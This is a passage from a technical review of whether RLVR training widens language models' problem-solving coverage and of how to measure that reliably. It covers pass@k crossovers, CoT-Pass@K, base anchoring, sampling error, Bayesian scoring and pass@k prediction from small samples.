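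Another assumption is that a model cannot solve a problem if all its attempts fail, but after 256 failures its success probability p could still be as high as 1.2% with 95% confidence. Suppose model A's success probability on the harder half is 0.001 instead of zero. Its pass@100 is 54.8%, so its curve still looks almost flat up to that point. Its pass@1,000 is 81.6%, and with 10,000 attempts it solves nearly every problem. The two models can then solve the same problems but need different numbers of attempts.

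The crossover better supports a narrower conclusion. If a base model regularly finds valid solutions to some problems within a few hundred attempts, it could already write such solutions before RLVR, so a rise in pass@1 on those problems does not show that training taught the model to solve them.

Yue and colleagues go further and say that the base model can already produce all the reasoning paths of its trained version. Part of their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own solutions. However, this test used only two AIME problems with 16 solutions from each model, too few to support a claim about reasoning in general.

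### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the crossover occurs partly because pass@k credits correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning, are correct. It uses the usual pass@k formula, with c as the number of attempts that meet both conditions. For example, if four of eight attempts have the right answer but only one of those has sound reasoning, pass@4 is 98.6% and CoT-Pass@4 is 50%.

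Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, on five mathematics benchmarks. Checking so many long solutions by hand was impractical, so they had an 8-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one three times. They reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three.

The base model again caught up with or overtook the trained one on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because the problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. In one AIME 2024 solution, the base model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square and still reached the correct answer, 480.

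The other benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, which left little room for improvement. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the DAPO training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics problems and answers in other forms.

They also give a theoretical reason why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. Attempts with sound reasoning then receive higher rewards on average than flawed ones, so GRPO tends to make them more likely. But a flawed attempt that reaches the right answer still gets the full reward, and the argument does not guarantee improvement on new problems.

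The weak point is the judge, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge makes errors and can give different verdicts on the same solution. Even a small error rate matters at large k, because a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts a single attempt. Suppose a model never reasons correctly on a problem but reaches the right answer on 2% of attempts, and the judge accepts 10% of these. Its CoT-Pass@1,024 on that problem is then 87%.

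Requiring three approvals would reduce this to 2% if the judge's errors were independent. If the judge made the same mistake every time, the score would stay at 87%. The judge could also favour one model's style. It is instructed to mark missing steps as errors, so it may reject a brief but valid solution from a base model and accept a longer one from a trained model.

The AIME results partly conflict with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found sound base-model solutions to at least five of seven hard problems. The hand checks used a smaller model and a filtered set of problems, so both results could be right. The reply covers only mathematics, but the crossover also appears in programming, where passing a thorough set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

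### Training length, task and the largest k

Whether the curves cross also depends on the length of training, the tasks and the largest k tested. Wen and colleagues cite several conflicting findings from 2025. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported higher pass@k after RLVR for k up to 1,024, with a particularly persistent lead on LiveCodeBench. Another group found different patterns on highly complex puzzles than on mathematics. The ProRL paper suggested that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped too soon for real exploration.

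Longer training did not help in the experiment by Yue and colleagues with GRPO and Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4. This looks like overfitting to the 2,000 training problems. It is evidence against training longer on the same small set, but longer training on more varied problems could still help.

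Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model lost coverage only because its answers had become less varied. They raised its temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. Training with 32 sampled attempts per problem instead of 8 also helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained model as k increased.

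Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives a fuller pass@k curve for the same kind of comparison. The trained scores are averages over three training runs, and the last column shows results for a modified method called base anchoring.

| k | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with base anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
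| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

An evaluation that stopped at k = 64 would show the GRPO-trained model ahead at every k, but at k = 256 the base model leads by 0.8 points. On MATH500, the trained model is still ahead at k = 256, so any crossover there would need more than 256 attempts.

Zhou's results may not be an independent replication. On both benchmarks, the scores for the base model and Zhou's first GRPO run match those from Yue and colleagues to one decimal place at k = 1 and k = 256. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely.

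### How training can lose rare solutions

Zhou calls the crossover "pass@k inversion" and traces it to boundary problems, which the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated sampling to find a solution. In this study, p for these problems is between about 0.2% and 10%.

On a problem with p = 1%, a training group of eight attempts has no correct answer 92.3% of the time. When that happens, the model learns nothing from the problem under GRPO. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same parameters and make the model's answers less varied, so the rare solution can disappear before training has reinforced it.

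To test this explanation, Zhou grouped 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. GRPO lowered pass@256 on the boundary problems by 39 points on average. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper reports about 654 lost boundary problems but only about 201 lost problems across all groups.

Base anchoring protects a model's ability to solve problems that the base model rarely solves. Before training on a problem, the method draws eight attempts from the original base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, a penalty for moving away from the base model replaces the reward-based update.

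With this change, pass@256 on the boundary problems rose slightly instead of falling. On all of Omni-MATH, the anchored model beat both ordinary GRPO and the base model at every measured k. Applying a similar penalty to every problem raised pass@256 to 70.3% but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%, although this comparison used a single run. In another single run, stopping training after 300 of 1,000 steps gave the same pass@1 as full training and a pass@256 of 70.2%, higher than the base model's.

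These results suggest that at least part of the loss comes from the training method, so better methods can avoid it. The evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

### When a gain at k = 1 has a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical account in which some loss is unavoidable. The analysis treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. Strategy j has weight w_j and solves problem x with probability q_xj, so the success probability on problem x is

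p_x = Σ w_j × q_xj

The idealised training process multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(τf_j), where f_j is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ measures the amount of training. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Strategies that work on many problems therefore gain weight while the others lose it.

The theorem that any rise in pass@1 lowers the success probability on some problem assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any change in the strategies' weights reduces at least one strategy's share, so the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that depend on that strategy.

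A lower success probability on one problem is not enough to make the pass@k curves cross, so Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the base model's hardest problems. Under this assumption, training makes those problems even harder to solve, and the base model must lead at sufficiently large k.

For example, suppose one strategy always solves 80% of the problems and another always solves the remaining 20%. The base model uses the first strategy 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 10%.

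| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 85.3% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 91.4% |

Training can improve a model without a loss when the assumptions fail. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, giving it more weight makes no problem harder. Even when each strategy is the best on some problem, a strong all-round strategy can sometimes replace several specialized ones without making any problem harder. If the hardest problems have a successful backup strategy, training can make some problems harder without causing a crossover.

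The theoretical model also assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so training in it can change how often the language model uses a strategy but can't improve one or create a new one. Liu's conclusion that RLVR cannot widen what a model can solve depends partly on this assumption. The theorem doesn't settle whether real training can create or improve strategies, which is the point in dispute.

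Liu trained no language models and compared the theory with published curves, including Zhou's. In Zhou's curves, the anchored model beat the base model up to k = 256. To explain this, Liu argues that ordinary GRPO was making a poor trade-off and that anchoring delays the crossover to a larger k. The published data stop at k = 256, so they cannot confirm this.

### Training on progressively harder problems

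Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a method that raises pass@k at large k. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw 256 attempts at each training problem to find out how hard it is for the current model.
2. Train on 20 to 43 solutions, written by a teacher model, to problems near or just beyond the limit of what the current model can solve.
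3. Apply GRPO to a suitable range of difficulties.

Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on each of five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the number of unsolved test problems fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 problems that their base models had missed but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

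These results show that a procedure including RLVR can widen the set of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, but not that RLVR alone did so, because training on the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation. The study compares base models, ordinary RLVR and the full method, but has no version trained only on the teacher's solutions. There are few of these solutions, but they target exactly the problems the model learns least from under ordinary RLVR.

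DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition solutions, scored only 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. A short limit on answer length could explain such low scores for a model that reasons at length. If so, some of its improvement could come from learning to finish its answers within the limit.

### Tool use and pass@(k,T)

A model that uses tools can gather information during an attempt, so its success also depends on how many rounds of tool use it is allowed. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define pass@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T rounds. For each T, they draw a separate set of samples and estimate pass@(k,T) with the usual pass@k formula.

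More attempts cannot always replace more rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model may have to search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality. If it does not already know the name, one search per attempt is not enough, however many attempts it makes.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small collection of paragraphs. They trained a second version to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. They then drew 64 attempts per test problem, allowing up to five searches per attempt on the search questions. The mathematics problems allowed no tools and served as a control.

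| 100 test problems of each kind | Starting model | After GRPO | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 solved | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

The usual crossover reversed on the dependent searches. The starting model was slightly ahead at k = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%), and the GRPO version took the lead around k = 4. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can expand a model's capabilities when a task requires several connected steps.

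The evidence for an expansion is weak. The GRPO version solved five dependent-search questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among six questions would occur 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, where Zhai and colleagues expected no effect, the GRPO version gained three problems and lost three. The difference between GRPO and imitation is clearer. The GRPO version solved nine dependent-search questions that the imitation version missed, and missed one that the imitation version solved.

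Imitation also made the model's searches much less varied. Over 64 attempts, the imitation-trained model used about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after GRPO. This may explain why imitation reduced the number of questions solved.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the GRPO result to a shift in probability towards strategies the starting model already had. This explanation fits poorly with their formal definition of expansion, which requires a problem that the starting model could never solve. If the starting model already had these strategies, more than 64 attempts might have revealed them. GRPO is better described as making some solutions common enough to appear within 64 attempts.

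### What a best-of-N comparison would show

Best-of-N also depends on the selector, so it could favour the trained model even where the base model has the higher pass@N. The table shows the accuracy of models A and B, from the worked crossover example, with different selectors when N is very large.

| Selector | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 45% | 20% |
| Majority vote, B's wrong answers all different | 50% | practically 100% |
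| Majority vote, B gives one wrong answer on 30% of attempts | 50% | practically 0% |
| Tests that accept all correct and 10% of wrong answers | 49.5% | 71.4% |
| Tests that accept all correct and 30% of wrong answers | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Perfect selector | 50% | practically 100% |

In Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH results, the base model's accuracy rises from 10.2% with one attempt to 69.1% with 256 attempts and a perfect selector. After 150 steps of GRPO, the model's accuracy rises from 25.1% to 68.3% under the same conditions. If a selector achieved the same share of the possible gain for both models, that share would have to be above about 95% for the base model to come out ahead. Weaver, the best selector in the earlier comparison, achieved 82% of the possible gain on its benchmarks.

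A user who wants one answer to a mathematics problem would therefore probably do better with the trained model, even with 256 attempts. The base model's advantage would be easier to use in formal proofs or well-tested programming tasks. By the same calculation, the GRPO version does better on the dependent searches in Zhai and colleagues' study once the selector achieves about 41% of the possible gain.

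## Choosing a measure when few samples are affordable

Many of the comparisons above used 256 or more attempts per problem, which takes more compute than many evaluators have. The table shows how much compute several measures need for one model on a 30-problem test such as the AIME, assuming 20,000 tokens per attempt.

| Measure | Samples per problem | Attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avg@1 | 1 | 30 | 0.6 million |
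| Avg@16 | 16 | 480 | 9.6 million |
| Pass@32 | 64 | 1,920 | 38.4 million |
| Pass@256 | 512 | 15,360 | 307 million |

The pass@k rows follow the common rule of drawing twice as many samples as the largest k. Comparing two models doubles every figure.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, ran 20 open models 80 times on each of 120 problems from four mathematics competitions. The 192,000 attempts averaged 15,434 tokens and took 7,445 hours of computing on H200 graphics processors. At the same rate, 512 attempts per problem with each model would take about 47,600 hours. Computing time for the same number of attempts ranged from 48 to 894 hours, depending on the model.

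Best-of-N also requires compute for the selector. A judge that reads 16 attempts at each of 30 problems processes another 9.6 million tokens, although reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one. Majority voting adds almost no compute.

An evaluator can use the same n samples to compute average accuracy, the all-correct rate, pass@k for every k up to n, and, if the final answers were kept, a majority vote. A small budget therefore limits how large k can be, but it rarely forces an evaluator to choose between measures.

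### Two sources of error

The sampling error of average accuracy comes from the randomness of the attempts. If all M problems have the same success probability p and the model makes n attempts at each, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / (M × n))

With 30 problems and p = 0.5, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for one sample per problem, 2.3 for 16 and 1.1 for 64. The error is smaller when p varies between problems, because attempts at very easy or very hard problems have more predictable results.

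Having few problems causes a separate error. If the 30 problems are a random draw from a larger collection, another draw would give a different score even if the evaluator knew every p exactly. The table shows both errors in percentage points.

| Samples per problem | Sampling error, every p = 0.5 | Sampling error, p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Both errors, p spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
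| 4 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 5.3 |

Only the sampling error matters for a claim about these 30 problems. If the claim is about competition mathematics in general, the error from the choice of problems matters too, and going from 16 samples to 64 barely helps.

The difference between two models' scores has a larger sampling error than either score. With 16 samples per problem and p = 0.5, the error in the difference is 3.2 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same problems removes some of the error that comes from the choice of problems, since a hard problem tends to lower both scores.

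### Rare successes

A small sample often contains no successes on the problems that matter most for pass@k at large k. If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 per attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. But 16 samples contain no success 85% of the time, and 64 samples contain none 53% of the time, in which case an evaluator can't tell the problem from an impossible one. It takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

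Such problems also make pass@k noisy when n equals k. Kazdan and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate for one problem is then

(1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k)

For p = 0.01 and k = 64, the standard deviation is 50 points, the highest possible for a score between 0 and 100%. If all 30 problems were like this, pass@64 would have a standard error of 9.1 points, the same as avg@1 at p = 0.5, which uses 1/64 as many attempts. If only six of the 30 problems were like this and the rest were nearly certain to be solved or missed, the standard error would be 4.1 points.

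### What low-budget studies report

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists how the developers of 21 open reasoning models measured pass@1 on AIME 2024. They used five or fewer samples per problem for eight models, and for three of those they used a single answer at temperature 0. They used 16 to 64 samples for 12 models, and the list has no figure for the remaining one.

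Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared four trained models with their starting models, but only at k = 1, 5 and 10. The comparison covers AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have 30 or 40 problems each, but omits the study's three larger benchmarks, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. They probably left these out to save compute, although the paper doesn't say so. They ran the larger benchmarks only three times per model, which is too few to estimate pass@5.

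*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* reports no best-of-N or voting results. It gives a reason other than budget for stopping at k = 32, so a limited budget is at most an inferred reason. The scores suggest that the budget allowed a larger k. One model has a pass@32 of 0.83% on AIME 2025, which equals a quarter of one problem out of 30. A score that low requires at least 128 attempts per problem in total, because one success in 64 attempts would add half a problem to the score.

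Two of the reinforcement-learning studies described earlier, by Yue and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues, set n equal to the largest k. They plausibly drew no more samples than that because of cost, although Yue and colleagues gave a reason unrelated to cost for leaving out best-of-N. Hariri and colleagues say that k is often close to n in practice because of cost. They add that computing and academic budgets may limit evaluations larger than their own 80 runs.

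### How omissions bias a comparison

Each omission can favour a different kind of method.

| Omission | Effect on a comparison of methods |
|---|---|
| Only pass@1 or avg@n | Favours methods that make common successes more common, even if they lose rare ones |
| k capped at 8 or 32 | Has the same effect if the curves cross above the cap |
| n equal to k | Does not bias a comparison chosen in advance, but favours the luckiest of several variants |
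| Larger benchmarks left out | Favours methods that suit the remaining problems, and adds noise |
| No best-of-N or voting | Favours methods that add correct answers too rare for a selector to find |

DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, illustrates the first two rows. In the comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues, it beat its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points at k = 1, 0.6 at k = 5 and 0.2 at k = 10. Reporting only pass@1 would show a large improvement and omit that the two models were practically equal at k = 10.

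Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that training did not consistently reduce the variety of answers. They write that pass@k fell only when pass@1 also fell, but some of their figures contradict this. II-Thought, another trained model, gained 2.5 points on AIME 2024 at k = 1 but lost 3.6 at k = 10, and DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points on AMC 2023 at k = 1 but lost 1.7 at k = 10. These differences may be noise because the test sets are so small. Either way, testing only up to k = 10 can't rule out the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found at tens or hundreds of attempts.

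The last row applies to the transformation method, which trains a model on several rewordings of each question. On AIME 2024, it raised the pass@32 of Qwen3-4B-Base to 57.4%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary GRPO, a gain of about three problems. If the model solves each of those problems only once or twice in 32 attempts, a majority vote would rarely choose the right answer, and a user without a reliable checker would gain little. The vote could have been run on the stored attempts, without new samples.

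The noise from n = k biases the reported score upward when researchers try several variants and report the best. Suppose five variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 4.1 points. The highest of the five scores will exceed the true value by almost 5 points on average.

### Seeds and small benchmarks

A seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator, so running a benchmark with ten seeds gives ten samples per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500, and report that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. One question is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.5 on AMC 2023, so a few lucky answers can change a ranking.

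The upper figure of 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because a score from independent attempts at 30 problems can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. The study's main results use ten seeds for the AIME, and their standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 0 to 8.9.

Some published improvements could not be distinguished from chance in the ten-seed evaluation. The OpenRS models, which were trained further from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8, and the best OpenRS model scored 31.3% with a standard deviation of 7.7. Dividing each standard deviation by √10 gives the standard error of each ten-run average, so the difference is 2.6 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is consistent with no improvement. DeepScaleR scored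 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, so its improvement is much harder to attribute to chance.

Changing the temperature also shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p shifted it by up to 8. Running the same model on five computer clusters produced differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Part of the difference between clusters may be sampling noise, since averages of ten runs on 30 problems would typically differ by several points across five clusters even if the hardware had no effect. More seeds can't remove a real hardware effect, so both models in a comparison should run on the same system.

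Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They found that the variance of the average was extreme with one run, still large with two, and much smaller with ten. They also advise tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks.

### Bayesian scores and intervals

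Ordinary error formulas can fail when n is small. If a model solves a problem in eight attempts out of eight, the observed success rate is 100% and the estimated variance is zero, although p could easily be 0.9. *Don't Pass@k*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, offers a Bayesian alternative. Hariri and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first attempt. After c successes in n attempts, the average of the updated distribution, called the posterior mean, is

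m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

The model's score is the average of m over the M problems, and its standard deviation is

√(Σ m(1 − m) / (M² × (n + 3)))

In the earlier example with 8, 4, 1 and 0 correct answers out of eight, the posterior means are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 42.5%, compared with an average accuracy of 40.6%. Its standard deviation is 5.8 points, which gives an approximate 95% credible interval of 31% to 54%, meaning that the true value has about a 95% probability of being in that range, given the prior and the data. The method can also give partial credit, since it handles more than two grades.

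With a uniform prior and the same n for every model, this score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so its benefit is the interval that comes with it. To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the scores' standard deviations. A result of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the order is right. They also give a simpler but stricter rule, which is to declare no winner when the intervals overlap. If the standard deviations are equal, this rule requires a gap about 41% larger than an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level does.

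The uniform prior pulls every score towards 50%, which can be misleading at small n. A model that fails all 16 attempts at each of 30 problems gets a score of 5.6%, with an interval of about 3.7% to 7.4%. If the model can't solve any of the problems, the interval excludes the true value of 0%, because the prior gives middling success probabilities as much weight as extreme ones on every problem. An evaluator can avoid the shift by reporting average accuracy and multiplying the Bayesian standard deviation by (n + 2) / n. Hariri and colleagues derive this conversion.

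Ranking two models with similar accuracy takes many samples. In a simulation with 30 problems, two models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 samples per problem, they were ranked correctly by their scores 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took 199 samples per problem, or 119 million tokens per model at 20,000 tokens per attempt.

Results from an earlier version of a model can serve as a more informative prior. In simulations, adding one to four old samples per problem improved the ranking of updated models when new samples were few. With eight or 16 old samples, the old results carried too much weight, and the ranking became worse than with the uniform prior as new samples accumulated.

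### How many samples a stable ranking takes

Hariri and colleagues also measured how many samples it takes for the ranking of 11 models to match the ranking from all 80 samples and stop changing. On average, their Bayesian method needed 44.2 samples on HMMT 2025 and 27.1 on BrUMO 2025, both university-run mathematics contests. The best pass@k measure needed about 69.5 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, even the Bayesian ranking did not reliably settle within 80 samples. With 20 models, some resampled runs on every benchmark failed to settle. The criterion is strict, since one swap between two nearly equal models counts as a failure.

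This test favours average accuracy over pass@k because the reference ranking is based on average accuracy. Pass@8 gives more weight to hard problems, so it can rank models differently from the reference no matter how many samples are drawn. Consistent with this, the later ranking study by Hariri and colleagues found that pass@2 disagreed slightly with the reference ranking on HMMT 2025 even when it used all 80 samples. The results therefore show that average accuracy needs fewer samples to rank models by average accuracy, but not that pass@k is a poor measure of how many problems a model can solve in k attempts.

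The ranking study tested 72 ranking methods on 20 models, including voting rules and rating systems like those used in chess. It used Kendall's τ to measure agreement between rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With all 80 samples, the average τ between the other methods and the reference was 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark, and 19 to 34 methods reproduced the reference ranking exactly.

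With one sample per problem, the best methods reached a τ of 0.78 to 0.86 on the individual benchmarks. The best τ on AIME 2024 was 0.78, which means about 21 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Pooling all four benchmarks raised the best τ to 0.865, which a simple average achieved. The choice of ranking formula therefore matters little compared with the amount of data.

The study used a single greedy answer per problem as a prior, which adds little compute. With one ordinary sample, this prior reduced the variation between rankings by 16% to 52%. It raised average agreement by 0.008 to 0.049 on three benchmarks but lowered it by 0.022 on HMMT 2025. On the pooled benchmarks, τ fell from 0.865 to 0.786. Hariri and colleagues advise using the greedy prior only after a small pilot has shown that greedy and sampled answers rank the models similarly.

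### Predicting pass@k beyond the sample size

The usual pass@k estimator is undefined when k exceeds n, so a score for larger k has to be a prediction. In October 2025, Kazdan and colleagues proposed a method that predicts pass@k for k up to 1,000 from an average of 1 to 100 samples per problem. It works as follows:

1. Find the problems with the fewest successes so far. Among these, attempt the one with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random.
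2. Grade the attempt, update the counts, and repeat until the budget runs out.
3. Assume that success probabilities across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.
4. Choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
5. Calculate pass@k for that distribution.

In step 4, the probability of s successes in b attempts at one problem is

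C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The fit multiplies these probabilities over all problems and finds the largest product. The formula works with a different b for each problem, so the evaluator can concentrate attempts on the hard ones. The prediction in step 5 is

1 − β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

with one factor for each of the k attempts. For example, α = 0.5 and β = 1.5 give a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@10 of 66.4%, a pass@100 of 88.8% and a pass@1,000 of 96.4%.

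Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a simpler estimator and large samples, the best number of attempts at a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This is highest at p = 1/(2k), or about 0.016 for pass@32. At k = 1 it is highest at p = 0.5 and changes slowly around that value. Estimating average accuracy therefore takes roughly equal numbers of attempts per problem, while estimating pass@k benefits from more attempts at the hard ones.

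Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, using 10,000 recorded attempts at each to provide the true values. Its predictions were the closest to those values across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the earlier methods' error. One of the earlier methods fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, and it sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

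In a simulation of 64 problems, with p drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and a total budget of 256 attempts, the typical error in predicted pass@1,000 was about 0.2 points with the full method, 0.4 points with equal sampling and the same fit, and 17 points with equal sampling and an earlier fitting method. The simulation favours the new method because an even spread is itself a beta distribution.

Impossible problems, those with p = 0, are the most serious difficulty. A beta distribution has no separate group for them, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark where half the problems had p = 0.3 and the rest were impossible, so the true score at large k was 50%. With equal sampling, the fit treated some of the impossible problems as merely hard, and the prediction was too high. The adaptive method corrected the prediction much faster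 because it made most of its attempts on the impossible problems. Kazdan and colleagues also tried adding a separate group of impossible problems to the statistical model.

The fit can also be wrong for other shapes. In general, n samples per problem do not determine pass@k beyond n, so the prediction depends on the beta assumption. More data on the same problems may not help, because the fitted curve can converge to the wrong value. Like the usual estimator, the method assumes independent attempts with a fixed p. Each problem had only 10,000 recorded attempts, so the tests can't show how well the method handles success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000. Adaptive sampling also gives little advantage when most of the problems are hard, because it spreads the attempts almost evenly.

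An adaptive pool is unsuitable for estimating average accuracy because sampling on a problem often stops right after a success, which makes the problem's observed success rate too high on average. An evaluator who wants both numbers should first draw the same number of samples for every problem, compute average accuracy from those, and then sample adaptively.

### Dividing a small budget

If the aim is to estimate average accuracy beyond the test itself, using more problems reduces the error more than taking more samples per problem. For example, if p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, 480 attempts give a total error of 5.6 points on 30 problems, 3.2 points on 120 and 2.3 points on 480. The extra problems must test the same ability, because adding easy exercises to a competition set changes what the score measures.

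Pass@k and voting need several samples per problem, so the best division depends on the claim. A reasonable rule for small mathematics benchmarks is:

1. Include every suitable problem, and draw one sample for each before drawing a second.
2. Continue to about 16 samples per problem. Report avg@16 with its error, pass@k up to k = 8, and a majority vote.
3. If the claim concerns what a user would receive, run the intended selector on these 16 samples before paying for more attempts.
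4. If the claim concerns coverage, continue only on problems with no success, up to a limit fixed in advance, such as 64 attempts.

The last step saves many attempts without biasing pass@64. A problem solved within the first 16 attempts counts as solved within 64 whatever happens later, so the share of problems solved at least once is the same as if the model had made all 64 attempts at every problem. This estimate is as noisy as any other with n = k. Average accuracy must still be computed from the first 16 attempts.

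Suppose the budget is 40 million tokens per model and the test has 60 problems. Making 64 attempts at every problem would use 76.8 million tokens, but 16 attempts at each use only 19.2 million. If 15 problems remain unsolved, 48 more attempts at each of those use at most 14.4 million. That leaves 6.4 million for a selector, which is enough to judge all of the first 960 attempts if judging an attempt takes no more than a third as many tokens as writing it.

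For a claim about k above 64, the evaluator can fit the beta distribution to the final counts, since the fit allows for unequal numbers of attempts. The evaluator should label the result "predicted" and report how many problems the model never solved. If the budget is only one million tokens, or 50 attempts, it is usually best to attempt 50 problems once each and report only average accuracy.

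## Dividing a fixed token budget between long and repeated attempts

A budget of B tokens can pay for one attempt of up to B tokens, or for k attempts of up to B/k tokens each. More attempts give more chances of success, but each one has less room to finish. If p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds within t tokens, pass@k for one problem at total budget B is

1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k

A pass@k score therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives the length limit of each attempt.

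The best division depends on how p(t) grows. The table shows three invented problems with a budget of 4 million tokens. The first takes a lot of work, so an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time within half a million tokens, 7% within 1 million, 50% within 2 million and 93% within 4 million. On the second, each further token gives an unfinished attempt the same chance of succeeding. On the third, 30% of attempts succeed within half a million tokens and the rest never succeed.

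| Division of 4 million tokens | Long work | Constant chance | Early or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt of 4 million | 93% | 75% | 30% |
| 2 attempts of 2 million | 75% | 75% | 51% |
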